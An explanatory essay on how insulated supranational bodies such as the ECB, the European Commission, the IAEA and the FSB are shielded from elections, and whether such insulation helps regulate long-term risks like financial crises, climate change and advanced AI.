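# Insulated supranational bodies as regulators of long-term technology risk

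## What are insulated supranational bodies, and how are they kept apart from elections?

An insulated supranational body is an authority above the level of the state whose decisions elected politicians have deliberately given up the power to control. The best-known example is the European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the 21 countries that use the euro. The European Commission, which proposes and enforces EU law, has weaker protection, as do the organisations that write international technical standards and treaty agencies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Governments created most of these bodies to do jobs that governments do badly themselves. One such job may be handling slow-moving risks, meaning dangers whose causes build up over years while the burden of preventing them falls now.

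A prime minister can dismiss a finance minister at any time, and the minister has to defend painful decisions at an election that is seldom more than five years away. The president of the European Central Bank (ECB), by contrast, serves a single eight-year term and so has no reappointment to seek. Under the European Union's *Statute of the European System of Central Banks* (2016), only the Court of Justice can remove the president. It can act only at the request of the bank's own governing bodies, and only for serious misconduct or unfitness for the duties. Governments therefore cannot remove the president for raising interest rates against their wishes.

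A fixed term protects an official from politicians, but an official who leaves early can still influence which politicians choose the successor. In October 2026 Christine Lagarde, who became ECB president in 2019, announced that she would leave the following February, almost nine months early. McHugh (2026), in *ECB's president Christine Lagarde is resigning nine months early*, reported a widespread expectation that the timing was meant to let EU leaders choose her successor while Emmanuel Macron was still president of France, before an election in spring 2027 that the right-wing Marine Le Pen might win. Lagarde herself said she could "no longer remain neutral" and wanted to speak about more than monetary policy, according to The Brussels Times' *Who will choose the next European Central Bank president?* (2026). Whatever her reason, the leaders had settled on Spain's Pablo Hernández de Cos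 by late November, before the French election (Euronews, *Eurozone leaders back Spain's Hernández de Cos for ECB presidency*, 2026). Some will see this as defending the bank's independence and others as exploiting it.

### Delegation and the devices of insulation

Political scientists call bodies like the ECB non-majoritarian institutions. Thatcher and Stone Sweet (2002), in *Theory and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions*, define them as governmental entities that hold some specialised public authority of their own and are neither elected by voters nor directly managed by elected officials. National regulators, specialised courts and central banks all fit this definition. They get their power through delegation, a formal and revocable grant from elected governments or legislatures. Such a body is supranational if it stands above the state and its decisions can bind or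 strongly steer states or firms without each government's consent to each decision. A treaty conference where nothing happens until every government signs is not supranational.

Insulation is the legal and practical protection of a supranational body's decisions from elected politicians. It comes from a few devices, and designers can use some without the others.

- Appointment: several institutions share the choice of the head, so that no single one owns the appointee.
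- Term: the head serves for longer than an electoral cycle, preferably without the chance of renewal.
- Removal: nobody can dismiss the head over a policy disagreement.
- Budget: the body has money that a hostile finance ministry cannot cut.
- Mandate: a written goal gives officials something to point to when a minister complains. The ECB's primary one is price stability.
- Ban on instructions: officials may not take orders from governments, and governments promise not to give any.
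- Legal reversal: undoing all of the above takes more than an ordinary law.

Thatcher and Stone Sweet list four common reasons why politicians delegate power to such bodies. A delegate can make a promise believable, supply expertise that ministers lack, write detailed rules more efficiently than a legislature, and take the blame for unpopular policy. Making a promise believable requires the most insulation. Politicians can hire experts and keep the right to overrule them, but they have to give up that right if they want to commit their successors to low inflation. The reason is time inconsistency: the best policy to announce in advance is no longer the best one for the policymaker when the time comes to carry it out.

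Thatcher and Stone Sweet use the term "zone of discretion" for the powers that politicians grant a delegate, minus the instruments they keep for constraining it or annulling its decisions. A delegate with a small zone is an agent, which follows the current wishes of those who appointed it, while one with a very large zone is a trustee, which follows a fixed mandate even against those wishes. The political scientist Giandomenico Majone proposed this distinction, and a single institution can play both roles. The European Commission acts as a trustee when it enforces competition rules, because that power comes from the treaty. It acts more like an agent when it applies ordinary EU legislation, since the legislators can rewrite the law if they dislike the outcome.

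### Five cases, from strong to weak

The table below compares five cases on most of these devices. Its entries are based on the bodies' founding texts: the ECB's Statute, the *Provisions on the Institutions* in the Treaty on European Union, the IAEA's Statute, and the *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012). The Financial Stability Board (FSB) brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators to watch for weaknesses in the global financial system. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, are private associations of national standards bodies.

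| Body | Choice and term of the head | Removal | Money | Outside instructions | Changing the basic rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECB | European Council; eight years, once only | Court of Justice, at the bank's own request | Own capital, from national central banks | Banned | Treaty revision |
| European Commission | European Council proposes, Parliament elects; five years, renewable | Censure by Parliament | EU budget | Banned | Treaty revision, though ordinary law sets many of its powers |
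| ISO, CEN, CENELEC | Their members; short terms | A matter for the members | Members' fees and sales of standards; in Europe also public grants | No treaty ban | Vote of the members |
| FSB | Plenary, from its own ranks; three years, renewable once | No procedure in the Charter | Bank for International Settlements | Chair and staff owe duty only to the FSB | Consensus of the Plenary |
| IAEA | Board of Governors, with the General Conference's approval; four years, renewable | No set procedure; the Board controls the office | Budget that member states vote | Banned for the Director General and staff | Two-thirds vote of the General Conference, then acceptance by states |

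The ECB stands apart mainly because of the last column. Article 40 of its Statute lists the provisions that the European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, can amend by ordinary legislation. The list leaves out the ban on instructions and the rules on terms and removal. Changing those takes a treaty revision, which every member state has to ratify, so any one of the 27 governments can block it. The weak point is appointments, which politicians still control. According to the Council of the EU, an appointment needs the support of 16 of the 21 euro countries with 65% of the euro area's population. McHugh expected leaders to share out the three vacancies due by mid-2027 among countries in a package deal.

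On paper the Commission is just as independent, and the treaty calls it "completely independent". But its five-year term follows the Parliament's, according to the Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2024). Parliament elects the president and then votes on the full team of commissioners, the college. It can also dismiss the whole college with two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all members, and the replacements serve only the rest of the term (European Union, 2016).

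Members of the European Parliament propose censuring the Commission more often than they used to. *The Centre Is Holding* (2026), published by the Swedish Institute for European Policy Studies (Sieps), counts four censure motions in the two years after the 2024 election, compared with nine between 1979 and 2024. The first of the four, in July 2025, failed by 175 votes to 360, far short of the two-thirds majority required. Still, the Commission had needed Parliament's approval to take office, which it won in November 2024 by 370 votes to 282. No ECB president has ever had to win such a vote.

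The FSB barely counts as an insulated supranational body. Its Charter creates no legal rights or obligations, and its Plenary decides by consensus, so no member can be outvoted. The FSB (2021) repeated in its procedural guidelines that its decisions are not binding. It relies instead on peer pressure. Members commit to implementing international financial standards and review one another, and the FSB reports on how well they have complied. This pressure may influence a finance ministry's decisions, but it could hardly block them.

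Standards bodies can't issue binding law either, but public authorities sometimes give their standards legal effect. The EU does this with harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that the Commission requests. A firm that follows one gets a legal presumption that its product meets EU law, so a private association is doing something close to public rule-making. Thatcher and Stone Sweet's definition of delegation allows for this because it covers private as well as public recipients.

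### Putting a number on independence

Gilardi (2005), in *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, scores the arrangements that insulate regulators on an index from 0 (no independence) to 1 (full independence). The index averages five equally weighted parts: the status of the agency's head, the status of its board, its relations with government and parliament, its financial and organisational autonomy, and its regulatory powers. Each part is made up of items that a statute can set, such as the length of the head's term. A five-year term scores 0.60 on that item, and no fixed term scores 0.

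Gilardi applied the index to 106 cases in seventeen West European countries. The mean was 0.41 and the highest score 0.83. About a fifth scored zero, because a ministry did the regulating itself. Regulators of telecommunications and electricity scored about twice as high, on average, as regulators of medicines, food safety and the environment. Gilardi argues that governments insulate regulators where they need to reassure investors, who fear that the rules will change once they have invested in a network. Despite exceptions (Sweden's medicines regulator scored 0.69 and Spain's electricity regulator 0.44), the regulators closest to slow-developing dangers tended to be less insulated.

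The index covers national agencies, but some of its items carry over to supranational ones, including four on the head's term length, appointer, dismissal and renewal. On these items, in that order, the ECB president scores 0.80, 0.25, 0.67 and 1.00, an average of 0.68. The Commission president scores 0.60, 0.75, 0 and 0, an average of 0.34, though the zero for dismissal understates the protection provided by the two-thirds requirement. The IAEA's Director General scores 0.40, 0.25, 0.33 and 0, an average of about 0.25.

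That last figure shows what such a score can leave out. According to InDepthNews, Sigvard Eklund ran the IAEA for five terms, from 1961 to 1981, Hans Blix for four and Mohamed ElBaradei for three. Eklund's twenty years are far more than any ECB president can serve, but he needed the approval of states every four years, a dependence that a single long term removes. In a legal study of the IAEA's Board of Governors, to which the Director General answers, Fyhr concludes that the Board matters even more in practice than its legal texts suggest. Gilardi acknowledges that informal independence is probably more important than formal independence, and that his data do not show whether formal independence makes a government's promises more credible.

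### Insulated from whom?

Gilardi's index gives an agency funded by fees from the industry it regulates the full 1.00 for the source of its budget, and an agency funded by the government 0. This scoring is a sensible measure of independence from ministers, but it is close to backwards for independence from the regulated firms. The danger there is capture, in which the interests a regulator is meant to regulate steer its decisions.

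Supranational bodies differ in whom they are independent from. Standards bodies are far from voters and fairly far from governments, but close to industry, whose engineers do much of the drafting. The IAEA is closer to governments. Its Director General and staff may not take outside instructions, but the Board above them consists of member states, including those most advanced in nuclear technology. The ECB is well protected from governments and may not even lend to them, and its shareholders are national central banks, not commercial ones. The Commission can ignore orders from any one national government but is answerable to a directly elected Parliament, which makes it the least insulated of the five from voters.

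Distance from voters strains accountability, the duty to explain decisions to someone who can question them and impose consequences. The ECB reports at least quarterly, sends the European Parliament an annual report, and answers to the Court of Justice on points of law. But the Parliament cannot dismiss anyone at the ECB if it objects to what the bank reports, so the consequences are limited.

Scholars debate whether this insulation creates an unacceptable "democratic deficit", and they distinguish three sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from citizens having a say, output legitimacy from good results, and throughput legitimacy from fair and open procedure. Insulation reduces input legitimacy almost by design, so its defenders rely on the other two. Gilardi argues that these agencies reduce democratic legitimacy and are acceptable only to the extent that they deliver good results.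 The ECB has a harder time claiming full openness, because its Statute makes Governing Council meetings confidential and lets the Council decide whether to publish the outcome.

Advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the agents built on them, has revived the question of insulation because the incentives look familiar. Testing and delay set firms and governments back now, in a race that each fears losing, while the harm from skipping them may come later and in another country. The EU's AI Act already gives the supervision of general-purpose models to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission and so is only as insulated as the Commission is. The Act is also ordinary legislation, which Parliament and the Council can amend without changing a treaty. Proposals for a global regulator would have to start from something more like the IAEA, with states on the board.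 A single eight-year term, one of the classic ways to insulate officials, suits a central bank because its goal hardly changes from one decade to the next. It fits AI badly because nobody drafting a mandate today can be confident of what the models will be able to do by the end of 2034, eight years from now.

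## Why might insulation make a regulator look further ahead?

The main theoretical argument for insulation comes from monetary economics. Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) argues that even a policymaker who has the right goals, understands the economy and weighs the whole future does worse than one who sticks to a fixed rule. People act now on their guesses about what the government will do later, and a government that always does what looks best at the time is easy to predict and exploit.

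Kydland and Prescott's simplest example is a flood plain. Society would prefer that nobody build there, but once the houses are up, it makes sense to protect them with dams and levees, even at high cost. People can foresee this, so unless a law forbids it, they build the houses and the army's engineers then build the levees. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, but if a government did so, people would soon invent less. Kydland and Prescott point out that few people would seriously recommend that policy for patents, yet the standard advice on inflation rested on the same reasoning.

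### The inflation bias, step by step

Workers and firms agree wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster, labour becomes cheaper for firms and they hire more people. A government that has promised low inflation therefore has a reason to break its promise once wages are set. Barro and Gordon (1983, reprinted 2019), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model*, showed that it can't keep raising employment this way, because people who understand its aims will expect the extra inflation. The country ends up with too much inflation and no lasting gain in jobs.

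In a textbook version of the model, the policymaker tries to keep this loss as small as possible:

L = π² + λ(b(π − πᵉ) − k)²

Here π is inflation, ideally zero, and πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they set wages. Each point of surprise inflation raises employment by b points. The policymaker wants employment to be k points above its natural level, which is its level when inflation matches expectations. λ is the weight the policymaker puts on employment relative to inflation.

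By the time the policymaker acts, πᵉ is already fixed. The loss is smallest where its derivative with respect to π is zero:

π + λb(b(π − πᵉ) − k) = 0

But the public can do this calculation too, and expects whatever inflation the policymaker is going to choose. Setting πᵉ = π makes the surprise disappear and leaves:

π = λbk

Economists call this the inflation bias. With λ = 0.5, b = 1 and k = 4, inflation is 2% and the loss is 2² + 0.5 × 4² = 12. If the policymaker promised zero inflation and people believed it, keeping the promise would leave employment the same and reduce the loss to 8. But the policymaker would then do best to break the promise and choose inflation of 1.33%, which would cut the loss to 5.33. People therefore don't believe the promise.

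In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, Rogoff (1985) proposed that society appoint a central banker who cares less about employment than it does. If the banker's λ is 0.1, inflation falls to 0.1 × 1 × 4 = 0.4%. Society still judges the result by its own λ of 0.5, so its loss is 0.4² + 0.5 × 4² = 8.16, nearly as low as if a promise of zero inflation had been kept.

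| Who decides, and what people believe | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Society's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policymaker who can bind itself to zero | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Policymaker who breaks a promise that people believed | 0 | 1.33 | 5.33 |
| Policymaker with λ = 0.5 whom people see through | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Banker with λ = 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 8.16 |

Rogoff argues that a banker who ignored employment altogether would handle shocks badly. Suppose an oil crisis would cut employment by 3 points if the central bank did nothing. In the same model, the banker with λ = 0.5 lets inflation rise by 1 point and holds the fall in employment to 2 points. The banker with λ = 0.1 lets inflation rise by only 0.27 points, and employment falls by 2.7. With these numbers, the banker with λ = 0.1 is still the better choice on average unless the standard deviation of shocks exceeds about 6.6 points. The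 ideal banker in Rogoff's model therefore puts a large but finite weight on inflation. A regulator in a field full of surprises would have to worry about responding badly to shocks a good deal more than a central bank in quiet times.

*Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* offers a way round the trade-off, which is to keep a banker with ordinary preferences but set the inflation target below the ideal rate by the size of the bias. In the example, the banker would aim for −2%, end up at zero, and respond to shocks as fully as society would like. This works as long as a change in employment does not carry over from one year to the next. So a well-chosen mandate can do the job that Rogoff gave to a banker with unusual preferences.

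In a companion paper, Barro and Gordon show that fear of losing credibility may also lead a policymaker to resist the temptation to create surprise inflation, even without a formal rule. The outcome is better than under pure discretion but worse than under the ideal rule. An elected government that expects to stay in office for a while therefore has some reason to restrain itself, though one that expects to lose the next election has less reason to protect its reputation.

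### From money to regulation

Majone, who proposed the distinction between agents and trustees, extends Rogoff's argument beyond monetary policy in *The Credibility Crisis of Community Regulation* (2000). He applies it to any policy that depends on believable long-term promises, including economic and social regulation. Elections limit every government's time in office, and a new majority may legitimately undo what the old one did, so elected politicians have short horizons and no good way to commit themselves. The head of an independent agency is usually chosen partly for a personal commitment to its purpose, such as protecting consumers or the environment. Majone expects such a person to care more about the statutory goal than the government or the typical voter does, just as Rogoff's banker cares more about inflation.

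Utilities, whose regulators scored high on Gilardi's index, are the clearest case. Majone (1998), in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, notes that once a power station is built, politicians may be tempted to force prices below long-run costs. Some economic historians think this temptation explains why nearly thirty American states set up utility commissions between 1907 and 1922, taking regulation away from cities that could not convince investors they would keep prices high enough to cover those costs.

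Majone also gives a reason to make regulators supranational. If several countries agree to fine polluters heavily, each national regulator will be tempted to go easy on its own firms, and the other governments will find it hard to detect. Supranational supervision makes the commitment to heavy fines more believable.

Insulation makes a regulator's long-term promises credible only if the regulator is a trustee, free to decide independently of the minister who appointed it. *Two Logics of Delegation* (Majone, 2001) distinguishes delegation for efficiency, where an agent is enough, from delegation for credibility. An agent would break a promise whenever the minister would have, and because everyone can foresee this, delegating to an agent doesn't make the promise more credible.

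In a hypothetical example, a chemical firm can install a containment system in three years for €10 million. The law requires any plant that still lacks the system after three years to close. Closure would cost the country €25 million, of which the firm would bear €20 million. Letting the plant run without the system would cause illness costing €15 million over the following decades.

Suppose the deadline arrives and the firm has done nothing. Closing the plant costs 25 and leaving it open costs 15 in illness, so even a minister who counts every future illness in full leaves it open. The firm can foresee this and never installs the system, so the country bears a cost of 15 instead of 10. Now suppose the decision belongs to a regulator who counts illness at double its value and whom the minister cannot overrule. This regulator would close the plant, because 30 in illness outweighs the 25 that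 closing costs. The firm can foresee this too, so it pays for the system and the plant stays open.

The firm will pay €10 million to avoid a €20 million loss from closure if it thinks closure is more likely than not. Reforms that raise its estimate of that chance from 10% to 40% would not change its decision.

If the illness would cost €40 million instead, a far-sighted minister would close the plant without an independent regulator. A minister who counts only what happens before the next election would still leave it open. This is short-sightedness, which Kydland and Prescott explicitly say is not the source of time inconsistency. People who defend insulation as a cure for slow-moving risks usually have both problems in mind, but the models address only time inconsistency.

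### Do voters really discount prevention?

The best-known evidence on short-sightedness comes from American disaster policy. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) combined data on federal spending, disaster damage and presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 for the 3,141 US counties, excluding Alaska, which does not report votes by county. They compared each county with itself over time, controlling for nationwide effects in each election, to test whether the president's party gained votes where the government had spent money on disaster relief or preparedness.

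Raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county increased the vote share of the president's party by about 0.77 percentage points, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 spent. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, even though Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar prevented more than $7 of damage within a four-year election cycle and about $15 over the longer run. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

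The $15 is an average, and the next project funded would probably return less than the earlier ones. But there would still be a gap even if the return were much lower. Healy and Malhotra calculate that spending an extra $1 per person on preparedness in the 2000 election cycle, about $291 million in all, would have produced a net gain of around $4 billion.

Their tests of why voters behave this way give less support to the case for insulation. Preparedness projects that started and finished within one presidential term won no votes, so the problem wasn't that the benefits arrived under a later president. Relief in the final year before an election worked about as well as relief spread over three years, so voters weren't simply forgetting. Voters did respond to who got the money, rewarding relief paid directly to individuals but not relief for shared purposes such as clearing debris. Almost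 no preparedness money went to individuals, so it is hard to know whether voters would reward it if it did.

Voters can also change their minds about prevention, at least for a while. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, Californians approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control with 64% of the vote. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters called flood and hurricane protection their top concern, although the questions in the two surveys differed slightly. Healy and Malhotra also suspect that governments spend too much on airport security, a visible form of prevention.

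All of this supports the claim that elections give politicians a weak incentive to prevent disasters, but it doesn't show that officials who never face an election have a stronger one.

### Who supplies the long view?

In the inflation model, insulation alone does not improve the outcome. A banker who shares society's λ of 0.5 and has complete independence and a life term still produces inflation of 2% and a loss of 12. The improvement comes entirely from choosing someone with different preferences or giving them a different target. Independence matters because it stops the government from overruling that person. A regulator likewise needs both different preferences or a different target and protection from being overruled, and laws on terms and removal provide only the protection.

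An eight-year term also looks short beside many of these dangers. A risk that takes thirty years to mature would span almost four ECB presidencies, and the early presidents would not have to answer for it. Meanwhile, officials have careers, budgets and reputations to protect. Majone observes that many European commissioners are politicians who will resume their careers at home, which makes pressure from their own governments hard to resist. An agency that depends on governments for its money, as the IAEA does, has a similar reason to avoid annoying them.

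Professional reputation is the most plausible substitute for a long-term motive. Majone credits it with the success of the EU's medicines agency, where scientific committee members supplied by national authorities became more independent of their governments because they wanted an international reputation for good science. But reputation, like elections, gives officials little credit for prevention, because people notice a closed factory but not a disaster that never happened. Fear of blame might even make officials refuse anything that could ever go wrong, which would be cautious but not very farsighted.

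### Why do politicians actually delegate?

Majone's account also assumes that politicians give up power in order to make themselves believable. Political scientists have offered less flattering explanations.

In structural-choice theory, politicians design agencies to win fights with each other. Kelemen (2002), in *The Politics of 'Eurocratic' Structure and the New European Agencies*, describes two dangers they try to avoid. An agency may start pursuing its own agenda ("bureaucratic drift"), or a future government may turn the agency against the policy of those who created it ("political drift"). Insulation protects against political drift, but its creators give up some control today. Opponents of regulation also influence the design, and they push for weak structures and vague mandates, so some agencies are partly "designed to fail". A government that insulates an agency to bind its successors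 may well produce a long-lasting policy, but whether that policy is far-sighted depends on what the government locked in.

Another explanation, which Majone (1998) attributes to the political scientist Morris Fiorina, is that legislators delegate broadly to hide their responsibility for the results. Majone accepts that this happens but doubts that it explains why delegation was fairly rare in Europe for so long and then became popular. Legislators presumably wanted to avoid blame just as much when delegation was rare.

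The evidence is mixed. Telecommunications and electricity regulators score high on Gilardi's index, which fits the credibility explanation. An earlier test on 33 regulators in seven European countries, *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies* (Gilardi, 2002), also supports it.

Gilardi (2007), in *The Same, But Different*, then compared regulators with central banks and found opposite patterns. Central banks are more independent in countries where many parties or chambers must agree to change the law, while regulators are more independent where few must agree. Governments that ran a high risk of losing office to rivals with different aims had more independent regulators, as the theory about binding successors predicts, but less independent central banks. Gilardi presents this as a puzzle that existing theories can't solve. It is a reason not to assume that findings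 about central banks also apply to regulators of medicines or chemicals.

The credibility explanation fits less well at EU level. Kelemen traces the six regulatory agencies that the EU created between 1990 and 1994 to a bargain between the Commission, which wanted more regulatory capacity but knew that governments would not give it more staff, and the governments, which agreed to the agencies but limited the agencies' powers and put their own appointees on the boards.

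Christensen and Nielsen (2010) tested the credible-commitment explanation on the EU's agencies. It described the Commission's stated ideals quite well, but they found little sign that member governments accepted it. When governments settled an agency's design in the Council, the more legal authority they gave it, the less formal autonomy it had.

An older study of EU legislation also counts against the credibility explanation. Franchino (2002) analysed 601 provisions that gave powers to the Commission and found that legislators generally attached more constraints when the aim was credibility than when it was efficiency, the opposite of what Majone's theory predicts.

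European law may account for part of this pattern. The long-standing Meroni court doctrine limits how much discretion the Commission can pass to bodies that the treaties do not mention, although Kelemen doubts that judges would block an agency that all the main institutions supported. Christensen and Nielsen also measured formal design, so their result doesn't show how boldly the agencies behaved. Still, the argument for insulation depends on bodies having both real power and real independence, and European governments have tended to grant one at the expense of the other, with the ECB as the major exception.

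### Where the argument is strongest

The ECB's unusual features help show when the argument applies. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, later turned similar considerations into tests for delegation.

First, outsiders can check whether a central bank is keeping its promise on inflation, because the figures come out every month. If nobody can measure success, "follow the mandate" means little more than "use your judgement", and firms can't tell a faithful trustee from a lazy one.

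The argument for insulation also requires settled preferences. In calm times most people want low inflation, and they waver only when a particular rise in interest rates hurts. An insulated central bank that raises rates anyway is arguably serving their considered wishes. But if people disagree about the goal itself, such as how much growth to give up for a small reduction in a distant risk, insulation lets one side win and makes the result hard to reverse.

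Finally, the government must have a real incentive to break its promise, and somebody must already be acting on the expectation that it will. Kydland and Prescott argue that economic policy is not a "game against nature", because people respond to the policy they expect. House-builders respond to what they think the government will do about floods, and firms respond to what they think it will do about safety rules. Earthquakes don't depend on anyone's expectations. A government that neglects to prepare for them may be making an expensive mistake, but a more believable promise would not make them any weaker. It needs to spend money on preparation, which an insulated body can do only if somebody gives it a budget.

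## How have independent central banks dealt with risks that build up over years?

Governments have insulated central banks more thoroughly, and for longer, than almost any other kind of regulator, so central banks offer the best test of whether insulation helps regulators manage long-term risks. They have done fairly well on inflation, the problem economists had in mind when they argued for insulation. Their record on financial crises and climate change is much weaker.

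### Inflation

Economists have tested the claim that independent central banks keep inflation lower mostly by comparing countries. In *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, Alesina and Summers (1993) scored the independence of central banks in sixteen OECD countries and compared the scores with each country's economic performance. Countries whose politicians controlled the central bank tended to have higher and more variable inflation. Between 1955 and 1988, inflation averaged about 3% a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent banks, and about 8% in Spain and New Zealand, whose banks were among the least independent.

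They also found little evidence that political control affected growth, unemployment or real interest rates. This finding is more favorable to independence than Rogoff's theory, which predicted that an inflation-averse central banker would lower inflation but cause bigger swings in employment. These countries don't seem to have faced that tradeoff.

Sixteen countries is a small sample, though, and other economists soon doubted that independence was the cause. Campillo and Miron (1996), in *Why Does Inflation Differ Across Countries?*, considered other explanations, such as a country's openness to trade and how much its government gains from using inflation as a kind of tax. They found that these two factors mattered a good deal and that central bank independence was relatively unimportant.

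The economist Adam Posen argued in 1995 that banks and other financial firms dislike inflation and lobby against it. In his account, they get both low inflation and an independent central bank to protect it where they have enough political weight, but a statute won't hold prices down without their support. If he is right, the example of central banks is discouraging for other fields, because central bankers had a rich, well-organised industry that supported prevention, while regulators of chemicals or AI usually face one that opposes it.

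In *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance*, the Congressional Research Service made a related criticism to US legislators, arguing that these studies identify the immediate reason for low inflation but not the ultimate one. It also pointed out that some samples mix years of fixed and floating exchange rates, though central banks behave very differently under the two systems whatever their official goal.

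Statutes can also be misleading about how independent a central bank is. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) noted that actual independence depends on informal arrangements, the quality of the bank's research department and the personalities of the people in charge. They found that legal independence was a poor guide to inflation in developing countries, and that how often governors were replaced was a better one.

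Newer indices track the legal independence of central banks year by year in more than 150 countries, so researchers can see what happens when a country changes its law. Garriga and Rodriguez (2019), in *More Effective Than We Thought*, used a new dataset of this kind to study 118 developing countries between 1980 and 2013. Greater legal independence was associated with lower inflation, and the association was stronger in democracies. These results call for some caution because countries often reform their central banks after high inflation, which might have fallen anyway.

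Among rich countries, the link between central bank independence and good performance is harder to find. *What matters for central banks?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes an analysis of 37 advanced economies in which the general quality of a country's institutions predicted good performance, while independence, exchange-rate arrangements and inflation targets had no significant effect. But many of those countries share the ECB, and most of the others also have independent central banks, so independence varies little within the group. Independence probably does help, but nobody has established by how much.

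The ECB responded late to the inflation surge of 2021 and 2022. It first raised interest rates in July 2022, when inflation had already passed 8%, and inflation peaked at 10.6% that October. Once it started, however, it raised its deposit rate from −0.5% to 4% in fourteen months, over complaints from leaders including Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni. Inflation was back near 2% by 2025. No government could have blocked the increases, and a finance minister with an election coming might well have ended them sooner.

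### The lending boom before 2008

Low inflation did not prevent a banking disaster. Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks as a bank and a research centre, explained the danger in their 2002 paper *Asset Prices, Financial and Monetary Stability*. When house and share prices rise, borrowers have more collateral, so banks lend them more, and the new lending pushes prices up further. Borrowers look safest just before prices start to fall. Borio and Lowe added that a trusted central bank can make a boom harder to spot. People who expect low inflation don't rush to raise wages and prices, so consumer prices stay stable and the central bank sees no reason to raise interest rates.

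They also tested a warning signal for banking crises by measuring how far credit (relative to GDP) and asset prices stood above their earlier trends in 34 countries since 1960. Credit far above trend was the best single sign of a coming crisis, and there were few false alarms when credit and asset prices were both far above trend. Borio and his colleague William White presented the argument at the central bankers' annual gathering in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, in 2003. White followed up in 2006 with the paper *Is Price Stability Enough?*

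Most independent central banks had reasons not to act early against such risks. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the US Federal Reserve, argued in 2002 that it was very hard to identify a bubble until it burst. He thought that raising interest rates enough to stop one would badly damage the rest of the economy, so it was better to deal with the damage afterwards. Plenty of academic economists agreed. Mandates also discouraged action, because a bank with an inflation target was doing its job if inflation was low. Some central banks also lacked the tools to act. The European Central Bank did not supervise commercial banks, and the Bank of England had handed that task to a new regulator in 1998.

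A 1994 law let the Fed write rules against abusive mortgages for every lender in the country, including those it didn't supervise, but it didn't issue broad rules until July 2008, after the market had collapsed. Around 2000, one of its governors, Edward Gramlich, had suggested sending examiners into the consumer-lending arms of big banks, and he later said that Greenspan had opposed the idea. The official US inquiry into the crisis singled out the Fed's failure to set mortgage standards. The Fed's leaders were free to act. They held back without needing outside pressure, largely because they trusted lenders to look after their own interests.

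Two central banks that did more don't fit the theory neatly either. The Reserve Bank of India, whose governor the government can dismiss at will, raised the amount of capital banks had to hold against commercial property loans in 2005 and again in 2006. Spain's central bank, which was independent, made banks set money aside in good years from 2000 onwards. Those reserves weren't enough, and Spain needed about €41 billion of European money to rescue its banks after 2012.

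### What regulators changed after the crisis

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and supervisors agree common standards for banks, published Basel III in December 2010. The committee raised the minimum for the best-quality capital from 2% to 4.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets, which are its loans and investments weighted by how risky they are. It also added a 2.5% buffer against losses.

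It also created an extra buffer that national authorities can raise during a boom, with a guide taken straight from Borio's line of work. Let g be the credit-to-GDP gap, meaning the ratio of private credit to GDP minus its long-run trend, in percentage points. The suggested buffer is then:

buffer = 2.5% × (g − 2) / 8, for g between 2 and 10

The Basel guide for the countercyclical capital buffer sets the buffer at zero when the ratio of credit to GDP is less than 2 percentage points above its long-run trend, and at 2.5% of risk-weighted assets when it is more than 10 points above. The buffer rises linearly in between. If the ratio is 6 points above trend, the guide gives 1.25%, so a bank with €400 billion of risk-weighted assets would need another €5 billion of capital.

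Like a written mandate, the formula helps officials resist bankers and ministers who insist that this boom is different. But a huge boom raises the trend against which the formula measures credit, so credit looks low for years afterwards. The Bank of England ignored the formula's result of zero and had the buffer at 1% by late 2018. It could then cut the buffer to zero in March 2020, when the pandemic hit and it wanted banks to keep lending.

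Governments also granted "macroprudential" powers, which are tools to protect the financial system as a whole, such as limits on risky mortgages. A Bank of England committee has such powers. The ECB took over supervision of the euro area's largest banks in November 2014, and it can raise the capital buffers a country sets for its banks but cannot lower them. This one-way power suits the problem well, because national authorities are more likely to do too little during a boom than too much. In the United States, by contrast, an elected president's Treasury Secretary chairs the council that monitors system-wide risks.

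These changes are an improvement, but they came after the disaster, and countries have been slow to carry them out. The FSB's (2025) interim review, published in October, found that countries had still not implemented the G20's reforms fully, promptly or consistently, and that this left the financial system vulnerable to shocks.

### Climate and the "tragedy of the horizon"

In September 2015 Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England and chair of the FSB, told insurers at Lloyd's of London that central banks' horizons were too short, a problem he called the "tragedy of the horizon". The horizon for monetary policy was two or three years, he said, and for financial stability perhaps a decade, but climate change would do most of its damage later than that. By the time climate change became a defining issue for financial stability, it might be too late to do much about it.

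In 2015 Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, said that the worst effects of climate change lay beyond the horizons of central banks as well as politicians. This was a notable admission, because defenders of delegation usually contrast short-sighted politicians with patient officials. Carney proposed a modest remedy, leaving climate policy to governments and asking for better information so that investors could see which firms were exposed. The Financial Stability Board set up a task force on climate disclosure that December. Two years later, eight central banks and supervisors founded the Network for Greening the Financial System, which grew to more than 140 members.

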